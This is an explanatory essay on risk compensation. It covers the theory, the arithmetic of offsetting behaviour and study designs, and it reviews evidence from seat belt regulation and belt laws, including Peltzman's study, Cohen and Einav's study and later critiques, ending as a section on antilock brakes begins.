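# Risk compensation: evidence from seat belts, HIV prevention and vaccination, and its bearing on AI safety

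## What risk compensation is and how to measure it

Risk compensation is an increase in risky behaviour caused by a measure that makes the behaviour safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. Someone who takes a drug that prevents HIV may stop using condoms. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described people as "using up" the safety they had gained. The extra risk cancels part of the protection, and in principle it can cancel all of it or even leave people less safe than before.

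Gibson and Crooks described risk compensation in 1938, before it had that name. They wrote that more efficient brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. In 1949 the statistician Reuben Smeed wrote that he expected drivers to compensate nearly always, but saw no reason why this should return accidents to exactly their original number, and his view is still a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman made the question famous in 1975 by arguing that American car safety rules had not reduced highway deaths, and some writers still call the phenomenon the Peltzman effect. Researchers have since looked for it in HIV prevention, vaccination and mask-wearing, and people who work on AI safety now ask whether safer AI systems lead companies to release more dangerous ones.

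Most of the dispute is about size, and about who ends up carrying the extra risk.

### Homeostasis, moral hazard and selection

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Smeed's. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that each person has a target level of risk, the level they are willing to accept. People keep comparing the risk they feel with this target and act to close the gap, roughly as a thermostat does with temperature. If an airbag makes a driver feel less at risk than the target, the driver speeds up until the felt risk returns to it. On this view, only measures that change the target, such as rewards for drivers who have not crashed, lower the accident rate in the long run.

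The standard example is Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand driving in 1967, which Vrolix (2006) recounts in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, although the roads had if anything become more confusing, and accident rates were back at their old level within about a year. Drivers apparently took great care until they got used to the change. That fits Wilde's theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are careful on unfamiliar roads.

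The case against Wilde's theory that drivers hold their risk at a fixed level is strong. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, pointed out that American deaths per mile were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and that the rate on some rural roads was over 800% higher than on urban interstates. Gaps that large should not exist if the theory is right, and no plausible conversion from deaths per mile to deaths per hour eliminates them. A defender can reply that only the *feeling* of risk stays constant. Evans allowed that this could be true, but then the theory no longer implies anything about accident rates, and Wilde never explained how to measure a person's target level of risk.

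None of this counts against risk compensation itself. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) usefully distinguishes compensation, which is a behaviour, from homeostasis, which is one proposed psychological mechanism behind it. Someone can therefore find compensation in the data without accepting Wilde's thermostat model.

Moral hazard is a similar problem in insurance. A policyholder takes less care because the insurer will pay for the loss, and the insurer cannot see how much care the policyholder takes. A seat belt creates a similar incentive, but it also makes a crash less deadly, while insurance only changes who pays. Any carelessness that insurance induces therefore adds physical harm without any physical protection to offset it.

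Selection can be mistaken for a response to a safety measure, because people who adopt the measure often already differed from people who did not. Evans discusses an American study in which drivers with a national sports-car racing licence crashed more often on ordinary roads than matched drivers without one. Their skill may have made them bold, or bold drivers may have sought the licence and would have crashed even more without the training. Conversely, if cautious people are the ones who buy helmets, comparing cyclists with and without helmets will hide any compensation.

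HIV researchers sometimes use "disinhibition" as another synonym for risk compensation. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) distinguish the two, using "disinhibition" for a loss of self-restraint in which a person no longer cares about the risk, such as when drunk. Someone who compensates still cares about the risk but believes it has fallen.

### The arithmetic of an offset

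Suppose a measure cuts the harm from each unit of exposure by a fraction *e*, and people respond by raising their exposure by a fraction *g*. Exposure can mean more miles or more sexual partners. It can also mean faster driving, provided that *g* counts the extra expected harm and not the extra miles per hour. Set the original harm at 1. What remains is

(1 − *e*)(1 + *g*).

If nobody changed their behaviour, harm would fall by *e*. This is the direct effect. With the behavioural response, harm falls by only *e* − *g*(1 − *e*). The response has eaten *g*(1 − *e*) of the gain, so the fraction of the direct effect that it cancels is

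offset share = *g*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

The offset share reaches 100%, and the measure breaks even, when *g* = *e*/(1 − *e*). Beyond that point the measure backfires.

Vrolix cites estimates that seat belts cut the chance of death in a crash by 40–50% for people in the front seats. Suppose the reduction is 45% and belted drivers expose themselves to 10% more risk. Deaths are then 0.55 × 1.10 = 0.605 of their level without belts, so they fall by 39.5% instead of 45%, and the offset share is about 12%. Exposure would have to rise by 82% to cancel the belt's benefit entirely. For a measure that is 90% effective, it would have to rise to ten times its old level.

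| Direct effect | Offset share if exposure rises 10% | Offset share if exposure doubles | Rise in exposure that cancels the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 400% | 25% |
| 45% | 12% | 122% | 82% |
| 70% | 4% | 43% | 233% |
| 90% | 1% | 11% | 900% |

The same increase in risk-taking can cancel the benefit of a weak measure but barely reduce that of a strong one. So we can tell very little about a measure's net effect from a finding that people took more risk unless we also know the measure's effectiveness, *e*. The formula treats *e* as fixed, but it may change with behaviour. For example, a belt that prevents 45% of deaths at moderate speed could prevent a smaller share at high speed.

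This applies only to the people and harms that the measure covers. For other people and other harms, *e* is zero and the remaining harm is 1 + *g*, so any rise in exposure increases harm. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) give the usual example of a driver with a belt and an airbag who goes faster to save time and puts pedestrians and cyclists at more risk. Similarly, if someone on a drug that blocks HIV but not syphilis takes more sexual risks, their risk of syphilis rises.

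If a fraction *s* of the original harm falls on people whom the measure does not protect, and exposure rises equally for both groups, the combined total is (1 + *g*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*e*). This effectively reduces *e* to (1 − *s*)*e*. If a fifth of the deaths were pedestrians, a belt that is 45% effective would act like a measure that is 36% effective, and the break-even rise in exposure would drop from 82% to 56%. With a smaller rise, the total would improve but pedestrians would still be worse off than before.

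Evans proposed a similar measure. He took the safety change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, and wrote the actual change as (1 + *f*) times that. His *f* is the offset share with its sign reversed. An *f* of 0 means no response, −1 means that the response cancels the whole benefit, and anything below −1 means that the measure does harm. *f* can also be above zero, if people become more careful. For example, fastening a belt might remind a driver that crashes happen. Evans put *f* for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2. He preferred the neutral term "human behavior feedback", because "risk compensation" assumes an explanation before anyone has shown that it is right.

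His survey of road studies found cases across nearly the whole range. Beams hidden inside car doors must have an *f* very close to zero, since hardly any driver knows they are there. In an experiment by Evans and a colleague, drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with their own car's acceleration restricted. Unrestricted acceleration gave them an extra half-second of margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of that margin.

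Evans placed painted pedestrian crossings at the far end. Over five years, cars hit 177 people in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More pedestrians used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thought the paint had made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. Another possible explanation is that different kinds of pedestrians, such as slower ones, chose the painted crossings.

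### Why trading safety away can be sensible

In Peltzman's model, risk compensation can be a reasonable choice. Drivers want to survive, but they also want what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and an earlier arrival. A safety device reduces how much safety they give up for a given increase in intensity, so they tend to choose more intensity. Usually the driver ends up both faster and safer than before, but less safe than the engineers calculated. The model doesn't determine how much of the safety gain the driver will trade away.

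If a 1% cut in the expected harm per unit of exposure raises exposure by about ε%, a measure with direct effect *e* multiplies exposure by (1 − *e*)^(−ε) and leaves (1 − *e*)^(1 − ε) of the original harm. The measure backfires only if ε is above 1. With ε at 0.2, a 45% measure raises exposure by 13% and has an offset share of about 15%. A 90% measure raises exposure by 58%, but its offset share is only about 6%. There is reason to expect a low ε for most activities, because danger is a small part of what limits them. Drivers, for example, are also limited by fuel costs and the risk of speeding fines.

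If drivers choose well and bear the consequences themselves, a count of deaths understates how much a safety device benefits them, because it leaves out the time and pleasure they gain. But pedestrians can bear some of the risk and get none of the saved time. People also misjudge risks. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, model people whose biased judgement leads them to run higher risks than they intend, and argue that a regulator can sometimes raise welfare by making an environment seem less safe.

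Evans doubted that drivers calculate in this way. He could not picture a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45, and he cited a traffic survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around in the air conditioning. His objection is fair against models in which drivers care only about time. It is weaker against Peltzman's, where driving intensity includes enjoyment, and people can respond when intense driving becomes less dangerous without calculating anything.

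### Hedlund's four conditions

Peltzman's model allows compensation to be anything from trivial to complete, so it helps to know when to expect it. Hedlund proposed four conditions, and expected no compensation if any of them was not met.

- **Visibility.** The person notices the measure. Evans knew of no case in which a change invisible to road users had produced a measurable response.
- **Effect.** The measure changes something for the person, physically or mentally. It may make the task easier, or it may make the person feel safer.
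- **Motivation.** The person has a reason to behave differently. Someone who already drives as fast as they care to will not speed up because the car has improved.
- **Control.** The person is free to change. Ordinary drivers have a great deal of latitude, since the police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A bus driver with a timetable and a speed limiter has much less.

In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjoernskau makes a similar point about the last two, that a person needs both a motive and the possibility of acting on it.

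Other researchers expect more compensation for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make them less harmful, a distinction Hedlund's list does not make explicit. They reason that drivers notice better brakes at every junction and learn within days what the brakes allow, whereas a belt or an airbag has no perceptible effect until a crash, which most drivers never have. Evans added that likely small penalties influence drivers more than remote catastrophes do, so the prospect of a $20 fine keeps speeds down better than the risk of death. He conceded that people would drive very gently in a car packed with dynamite, but in that case death would be a real possibility rather than an abstract one.

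These are rules of thumb about when a response is likely. They do not give its size, which takes data.

### What each kind of study can show

*g* is hard to estimate because it is the change in exposure that the measure *caused*, and nobody can observe the same people with and without the measure at the same time. The common designs, listed here roughly from weak to strong, use different substitutes for that missing comparison.

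**Before-and-after comparisons** use the same place at an earlier time as the baseline. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, object that it is often hard to establish what else changed. Evans describes a Nigerian state where motorcycle deaths rose from 5 in the two years before a helmet law to 18 in the two years after, an increase of 171% per registered motorcycle. This is weak evidence of risk compensation, because the numbers are tiny and officials may have got better at recording casualties.

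**Comparisons of adopters with non-adopters** use different people at the same time, so they are prone to selection bias, because the two groups may already differ. Following both groups and comparing their changes removes any fixed difference between them, but people can still adopt a measure because their behavior is about to change. For example, a man may well ask for an HIV prevention drug when he has just left a long relationship.

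**Staggered laws** are better, because individuals do not choose the date. If states adopt the same rule in different months, those that have not yet adopted it show what would have happened without it. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to American mask orders, using phone location data to measure how long people stayed at home. The method assumes that early and late states would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is a strong assumption when governments act because conditions have just got worse.

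**Eligibility cut-offs** come closer to an experiment. If a programme offers a vaccine to girls born after a certain date, girls born a few weeks before it should be nearly identical, as a group, to those born a few weeks after, apart from the offer. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate that holds only for people near the cut-off. It also measures the effect of being *offered* the vaccine, which understates the effect on those who took it.

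**Randomised trials** remove selection by design. Whether they can detect compensation depends on what the participants know.

In a blinded trial, some participants get the real drug and others a placebo, and none of them know which they have. This is the right way to estimate *e*, but it is useless for estimating *g*, because any change in behaviour should be the same in both arms. Suppose everyone thinks they have an even chance of being protected and takes 10% more risk. Infections rise by 10% in both arms, so the ratio between the arms stays at 1 − *e* and doesn't show the compensation. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, call this a frequently unappreciated point, and quote the European Medicines Agency saying the same about pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), the medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection.

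*Assessing the Health Impact of Water Quality Interventions in Low-Income Settings* describes a blinded trial of water-disinfection tablets in which researchers urged households to keep treating their water as usual. Reported boiling still fell by about a third over the year. Afterwards, 71.5% of the households with real tablets thought theirs were real, as did 71.2% of those with placebos. Because this belief was about equally common in both arms, comparing them could not show how it affected behaviour. Households with placebos that stopped boiling also lost the protection of boiling and got none from the tablets.

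One way around this is to compare participants by which treatment they think they received. In iPrEx, a large placebo-controlled trial of PrEP, 553 participants believed that they had the drug and 223 believed that they had the placebo. Those who believed they had the drug reported more partners, but they had also done so before the trial began, and the gap did not grow. Dunn and Glidden are wary of this result because most participants (1,429) made no guess and nobody yet knew how well the drug worked. People compensate for the protection they think they have, and guessing that they had a drug of unknown value gave participants little reason to feel protected.

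The cleaner solution is an open trial, in which people know what they are taking. PROUD, a British trial, randomly assigned 275 people to get PrEP immediately and 269 to get it a year later. For that year the groups differed both in the drug and in knowing they had it, which is the comparison that matters for policy. In principle, combining open and blinded trials can isolate the change in exposure. If a blinded trial shows a 45% fall in infections and an open one in a similar population shows 39.5%, dividing 0.605 by 0.55 gives a 10% rise in exposure. In practice, people may also take a drug more faithfully when they know it is real, so the ratio may reflect adherence as well as exposure.

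According to Rojas Castro and colleagues, the ideal trial would vary only the belief, by comparing people who think a measure protects them with people who think it does not. No ethics committee would accept the deception this would require. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* proposes a milder version for circumcision, which randomises who hears true information sooner and leaves everyone free to learn it.

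Randomisation does not solve measurement problems. Participants may misreport their sex lives, and in PROUD so few people completed the monthly questionnaires and daily diaries that the investigators relied on questionnaires from the start and end of the year instead. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* describes a trial in Dakar, and even though that trial was about risky behaviour, the researchers had no biological test to check what the women told them. Small trials also have wide margins of error, so "no evidence of compensation" may mean only that the trial was too small to detect it. If the upper limit on *g* is a 30% rise, the study has not ruled out compensation, but by the break-even formula it has ruled out compensation large enough to cancel the benefit of any measure more than about 23% effective.

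Slow adjustment is harder to measure. Drivers learn new brakes quickly, but nobody feels a vaccine working, and people come to trust one through doctors, friends and years of not falling ill. A one-year trial can end before that happens. PROUD could not easily have extended its comparison, because the comparison group also got the drug after a year. People who never take the drug may also change their habits if they come to think HIV is easier to avoid, and this would affect a trial's comparison group too. Trials of PrEP have also mostly enrolled people already at high risk, so they have missed men who always used condoms and might stop. Following whole populations for a decade would capture all of these changes, but they would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed in that time.

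## Seat belts and car safety rules

In the late 1960s the US government began requiring safety equipment in every new car. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* lists the main items: seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman's 1975 article compared that prediction with actual deaths.

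### Peltzman's projection

Peltzman first estimated what the death rate would have been without the federal rules. He fitted an equation to national figures for 1947 to 1965, before the rules, relating the road death rate to income, the cost of an accident, alcohol consumption, driving speeds, the share of young people in the population and a time trend. He then put the 1966 to 1972 values of those variables into the equation to project deaths without the rules, assuming the old relationships still held. He attributed any gap between projected and actual deaths to regulation.

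The actual death rate was almost the same as the projected one. Peltzman wrote that he was most confident in the result that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer car occupants died than the equation projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and there were more non-fatal accidents.

His theory predicts this pattern, and drivers need not change their behaviour enormously to produce it. If deaths would be 20% higher without the equipment, the equipment directly cuts them by one-sixth, and a 20% rise in dangerous driving is enough to cancel that cut. If a fifth of the people killed are outside the cars, occupant deaths then fall by 5%, other deaths rise by 20%, and the total does not change.

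Still, a regulatory effect of zero doesn't imply an offset share of 100%. Peltzman argued that the engineers' figure was too high because drivers respond to the devices, and because people wanted safer cars anyway, so some of the improvement would have come without any law. His projection extends earlier trends, including whatever safety people were already buying, and it cannot separate these two effects.

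His result also provides little evidence about the effects of *wearing* a belt, because the rules put belts into cars but most people left them unfastened. As late as 1985, only 19% of Americans used them (Maheshri and Winston, 2026, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*).

Peltzman (1975) made the behavioural claim more cautiously in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer treatment published the same year, where he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. In a much later interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*), he said that he had never told anyone not to wear a seat belt and that people who thought he had were misreading him. He called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still maintained that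 any regulation provokes some offsetting response, because it forbids people to do something without removing their reasons for wanting to, but he said the size of that response is still in dispute.

### Unstable equations and too many motorcycles

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, described a hostile reception to his work, mostly from highway safety specialists and allies of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Some of these critics supported their objections with good statistics.

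Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, contains H. C. Joksch's objections and a reply from Peltzman. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and used several that were correlated with each other. When he reconstructed the equations, he found them unstable, which is a serious defect in a projection. If income, drinking and the number of young drivers all rise together for twenty years, an equation can fit those years well while giving each variable the wrong weight. The errors only show when the variables stop moving together, and by then the researcher is already using the equation to estimate what would have happened. Peltzman had only nineteen annual observations for six explanatory variables, so his projection was vulnerable to such errors.

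Joksch also objected that Peltzman's comparisons between states gave different results from his national series for important factors. He added that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident record.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the evidence that regulation had harmed people outside cars. The rise in deaths that Peltzman found in this group included motorcyclists, whose deaths can increase because more people ride motorcycles, even if nobody drives a car differently. Using the same kind of model as Peltzman, but accounting for the involvement of cars and motorcycles separately and dropping proxy variables he considered distorting, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians. Peltzman replied to this critique too.

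In 1981 Robertson avoided the need for a projection by comparing vehicles that met the federal standards with vehicles that did not, in the same years and on the same roads. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. This method removes the problem of national trends but introduces selection bias, because by 1975 any car from before the standards was several years old, and people who drive old cars differ from people who drive new ones. Robertson adjusted for vehicle age, but this helps only to the extent that age captures those differences.

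Robert Crandall and John Graham reanalysed the national time series in 1984 with more years of data. They found some offsetting behaviour, but regulation had still saved lives on balance. Graham and Garber (1984) noted in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers still believed the standards had failed to save lives. Partial offset nevertheless seems the best reading of this first round of studies, because the claim of complete offset depended heavily on one fragile equation.

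### Watching drivers after a belt law

Laws that make people wear seat belts are a better test of risk compensation than laws that make carmakers install them, because they increase belt use quickly and on a known date. Australia and several European countries passed laws requiring belt use in the 1970s.

In the early 1980s, the British geographer John Adams compared road deaths in 18 countries and found that countries with belt laws had done no better than those without, and if anything somewhat worse. He concluded that belted drivers had taken more risks and passed some of the danger on to pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence is thin for so strong a conclusion, because the sample is small and the period includes the 1973 oil crisis, when fuel prices and speed limits changed by different amounts in different places. A government may also pass a belt law because its roads are becoming more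 dangerous.

Adrian Lund and Paul Zador tested risk compensation more directly, by observing drivers. Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory in July 1982, while Nova Scotia had no such law until 1985. Before and after Newfoundland's law, they recorded how fast people in both provinces drove, how closely they followed the car in front, what they did at yellow lights, and how small a gap they accepted when turning across oncoming traffic. Newfoundland's drivers did not become riskier relative to Nova Scotia's.

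This is good evidence of how people respond when a law pushes them into wearing seat belts. It would have detected faster highway driving that endangered only the people in the car, which counts of pedestrian deaths miss. It could not detect slow changes over many years, or decisions that roadside observers never see, such as whether to drive in a snowstorm.

### Cohen and Einav's 51 jurisdictions

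The most influential study of belt laws, Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), used annual data from the 50 American states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by the end of the period every state except New Hampshire had one. Unlike most earlier researchers, Cohen and Einav also had data on how many people in each state actually wore belts. These data came mainly from observers whom the states posted at intersections to look into cars.

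Road deaths fall into two groups. Car occupants, who account for about 35,000 deaths a year, are protected by seat belts but endangered by any extra recklessness the belts cause. Non-occupants, who account for about 5,000, are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and belts can affect them only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, non-occupant deaths should rise with belt use.

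Simply comparing pedestrian deaths in places with different rates of belt use is misleading, because belt use is *endogenous*, meaning that it responds to the same dangerous road conditions that cause deaths. Even if belts had no effect on how anyone drives, an icy state might have 60% belt use and 5 pedestrian deaths per billion miles driven, while a mild one had 40% belt use and 4 deaths. A comparison of the two would show that 20 percentage points more belt use goes with a 25% higher pedestrian death rate, which looks like risk compensation. Cohen and Einav think this is probably why Christopher Garbacz and Alf Erling Risa, in earlier studies, found more deaths where more people wore belts.

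They dealt with the problem in two stages. They first gave each state and each year its own constant in the equation. These constants, called fixed effects, account for anything permanent about a state, such as its winters, and anything that affects the whole country at once, such as the spread of airbags. The estimate is then based on how a state's deaths change, relative to the national trend, when its own belt use changes.

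But conditions within a state also change. If deaths rise and the state responds with a belt campaign, belt use and deaths again rise together. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws as *instruments*. They predicted each state's belt use from whether it had a law and how the police enforced it, then related deaths only to the predicted use. If legislatures do not time their laws in response to the death rate, deaths do not influence this predicted use. The method also removes the bias that random errors in the belt surveys would cause.

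The laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points under *secondary* enforcement, where police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. They raised it by about 22 points under *primary* enforcement, where police can stop a car just because the driver is unbelted. In four states that repealed their laws and later reinstated them, belt use dropped sharply and then recovered.

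The table gives the estimated change in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles if belt use rose from zero to 100%.

| Method | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple regression | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| With fixed effects | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| With fixed effects and laws as instruments | −0.52 | +0.07 |

In the simple regression, seat belt use appears to increase deaths among both occupants and non-occupants. With fixed effects, it appears to reduce occupant deaths, and adding the instruments doubles the estimated reduction. In both of these later regressions, the estimated effect on non-occupants is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Cohen and Einav concluded that there is no strong support for Peltzman's theory. Restricting the non-occupants to pedestrians did not change the result, nor did a smaller check on the total number of accidents, which used six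 years of data from 17 states.

Using instruments raised the non-occupant estimate slightly, although the argument about feedback suggests it should have fallen. The shift is well within the margin of error, but it means that the fixed effects, rather than the instruments, removed the false evidence of compensation by controlling for permanent differences between dangerous and safe states.

Using seat belt laws as instruments for belt use requires two assumptions. The first is that states did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav found no sign that trends in deaths predicted when a state would act, and a government survey of how the laws came about attributed their timing to crowded legislative agendas and politics. The second is that a law affects deaths only by getting people to wear belts. If a law arrives with a general road safety campaign, the campaign may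 make drivers more careful and so could mask some compensation, a possibility no test can fully exclude.

### Did anyone outside the car pay for it?

Only 5,000 of the 40,000 deaths are informative, so a result that is not statistically significant can still be consistent with a substantial effect. Before the laws, non-occupants died at a rate of about 0.35 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Cohen and Einav's estimate implies that a rise of 20 percentage points in belt use increases non-occupant deaths by about 4%, with a plausible range, based on the standard error, of roughly −4% to +12%. When they used logarithms, they estimated that a rise from 30% to 50% reduces these deaths by 2%, with a range of about −13% to +10%. Both ranges are consistent with moderate compensation, though not with a very large increase in pedestrian deaths.

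A few results do appear to support risk compensation. When Cohen and Einav modeled deaths directly against the laws, without including belt use, primary enforcement was associated with a rise of about 9% in non-occupant deaths in the logarithmic model. The result held when they changed the sample but disappeared in the linear model. They said they could not explain it, but doubted that it was compensation because belt use itself was not associated with a similar rise.

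In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022, published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024), Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced the original results and extended the data to 2019, which added 21 states that had tightened their laws from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used newer methods that avoid a bias the older method can have when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Secondary laws had weaker effects, which depended on the choice of model. For non-occupants, nearly all the main estimates were close to zero, and the puzzling 9% estimate shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant in the longer data. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more non-occupant deaths in three of four versions.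 They acknowledged that compensation would produce this pattern.

An earlier study by William Evans (not the Leonard Evans of the road survey) and John Graham had reached broadly similar results. They examined the first American belt laws, up to 1987, and found that the laws saved many occupants. They also found weak evidence of extra deaths among some non-occupants, but these were few compared with the lives saved. They warned that drivers might need several more years to adjust fully, though the flat results up to 2019 should reduce that concern. Cohen and Einav also cite Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, who found more non-occupant deaths after Britain's law, and a study of New Jersey in which accidents became less deadly but more frequent.

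A pessimistic reading is that the 9% increase in deaths outside cars is real and results from risk compensation. In the same logarithmic version, primary laws cut occupant deaths by about 6%. At the national totals of the time, these effects would mean roughly 2,070 fewer deaths inside cars and 440 more outside them. The laws would still save many lives overall, but the added deaths among people outside cars would offset about a fifth of the gain.

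### Fewer lives than the government expected

Cohen and Einav estimated that each percentage-point increase in belt use saves 136 lives a year. In the late 1990s the federal government wanted to raise use from 68% to 90%. The government estimated that this would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav's estimates ranged from 1,500 to 3,000, depending on the version of the model.

The government's figure of 5,536, which was about 14% of all road deaths, is close to what simple arithmetic gives for a belt that prevents 45% of deaths. At 68% use, deaths are 1 − 0.45 × 0.68 = 0.694 of what they would be with no belts. At 90% use they are 0.595, which is 14% lower. The calculation assumes that new wearers are as likely to crash as anyone else and drive as they did before.

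We can run the same arithmetic backwards to estimate how effective belts appear to be once behaviour and selection are included. Before the laws, about 30% of people wore belts and occupants died at a rate of 2.12 per 100 million miles. If going from no belts to universal belts removes 0.52 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate with no belts would be 2.12 + 0.30 × 0.52 = 2.28, and the apparent effectiveness of belts would be 0.52/2.28, or 23%. Using the 0.63 that Anderson and his colleagues got from data up to 2019, it would be 27%. Both figures are a little more than half of the 45% that engineers expected.

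If compensation explained the whole shortfall, its offset share would be 40 to 50%. To reduce belts' effectiveness from 45% to 23%, drivers would have to become 40% more dangerous when they buckled up (0.55 × 1.40 = 0.77). If they endangered pedestrians to the same degree, a rise in belt use from 30% to 50% would increase non-occupant deaths by about 7%. That is within Cohen and Einav's margins of error, so their test cannot rule out compensation of this size. However, a 40% change is large and hard to reconcile with the lack of any visible change in Newfoundland.

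Compensation could also harm only the people in cars. A belted driver who goes faster on an empty rural highway increases the danger to himself, his passengers and other motorists, but to few pedestrians. Cohen and Einav's comparison of people inside and outside cars would not detect this, and their data on total accidents are weak because police record minor accidents unevenly.

Selection seems more likely to explain much of the gap. Earlier studies found that cautious people are more likely to obey belt laws. If the people a law persuades to wear belts have half the average risk of a fatal crash, a belt that prevents 45% of their deaths will appear to prevent about 23% of everyone's, even if nobody drives differently. Cohen and Einav give a similar explanation. The government based its figure on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from the use that observers record at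 intersections. The observers also worked in daylight in the middle of the week, while many fatal crashes happen on Saturday nights.

If there is selection, and careful drivers buckle up first, later increases in belt use should save more lives than early ones, because they reach reckless drivers. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Anderson's team got almost the same figure for the whole period to 2019 as for the original years, which doesn't suggest that people who buckled up later benefited more.

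Chance may explain some of the remaining shortfall. At the upper end of the margin of error, the longer data imply an effectiveness of about 43%, which is within the 40–50% range from laboratory studies. So the shortfall might be much smaller than it looks. I would guess from these results that selection and chance explain most of it and compensation a smaller part, but no belt-law study has measured how much each contributes.

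### Can crash data measure what belts do?

All of this takes the 45% figure as given. Maheshri and Winston, economists at the University of Houston and the Brookings Institution, argue against doing so. They say that researchers cannot identify the effect of belts on road deaths from crash tests and police accident reports, the two main sources for such figures.

A driver's chance of dying on the road is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it:

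P(death) = P(crash) × P(death given a crash).

A seat belt directly lowers the chance of dying in a crash, and may also change the chance of crashing by changing how people drive. Crash tests use dummies, so they cannot measure changes in driving. Police reports cover only people who have crashed, so they cannot show whether belts change the chance of crashing. If wearing a belt leads drivers to crash more often, belts prevent a smaller share of deaths overall than they do in crashes. Comparing belted with unbelted people in police reports can also mislead, because belted people are more cautious and may have milder crashes.

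Maheshri and Winston extend the criticism to a method that Leonard Evans published in 1986. Evans compared belted and unbelted people in the same car, so that both had been through the same crash, and estimated that belts cut the risk of death by 42%. Maheshri and Winston object that people who ride with someone whose belt habit differs from their own are an unusual group, and that the method still includes only cars that crashed.

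They are right that neither source can detect risk compensation, but they go too far in calling the defence that such work is still informative "an empty vessel". It is informative because nobody can calculate an offset share without the second factor, the direct effect. Cohen and Einav's data show that belt laws saved lives, but only a comparison with the crash evidence shows that the laws saved fewer than expected. Evans's method is well suited to estimating the direct effect because a driver's recklessness affects both people in the car.

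Their main numerical argument compares estimates by method. They write that crash and police data give reductions in deaths of around 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states give about 10%, and they attribute the gap to bias in the crash and police data. They concede that the studies measure different things, but they underestimate how much this matters.

| Evidence | Reduction in deaths | What the figure measures |
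| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash tests | 25–69% | Risk to a belt wearer in a crash |
| Police reports | 42–64% | Risk to a belt wearer in a crash |
| State belt laws | 4–9% | All occupant deaths after a law |
| State belt laws, per wearer | 23–27% | Apparent effect of wearing a belt, by the arithmetic above |
| Peltzman's projection | 0% | All road deaths after a package of vehicle rules |

The 4–9% figure is the effect of a seat belt law, which led perhaps one person in five to start wearing a belt. Comparing it with the effect of wearing a belt makes the gap look several times larger than it is. The like-for-like comparison is roughly 25% against 45%, and the remaining gap could reflect the proposed bias, selection or noise.

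They cite recent history as support. Belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, but road deaths fell by only about 2%, and they find it difficult to name other changes that could have hidden a large benefit from belts. Smartphones are an obvious example of such a change. Americans also drove more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by considerably more than 2%.

Maheshri and Winston accept Cohen and Einav's state-by-state approach as credible, so their critique does not undermine the best evidence on belt laws. They argue that legislators, misled by inflated estimates, acted too early, when nearly two-thirds of the public opposed compulsory belts in a 1984 poll and many drivers found belts a nuisance. Whether the nuisance outweighed the benefit depends on the size of the benefit, since a belt that cuts a driver's risk of death by a quarter justifies much more inconvenience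 than one that cuts it by a tenth.

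## Brakes, airbags, driver assistance and motor racing

Antilock brakes, unlike seat belts, change how a car handles. Without them, a driver who brakes too hard can lock the front wheels, and the car then slides straight ahead even if the driver turns the steering wheel. An antilock system detects when a wheel is about to lock and releases and reapplies its brake many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer. Drivers can feel the system working, and they can use the extra control to brake later or follow more closely.

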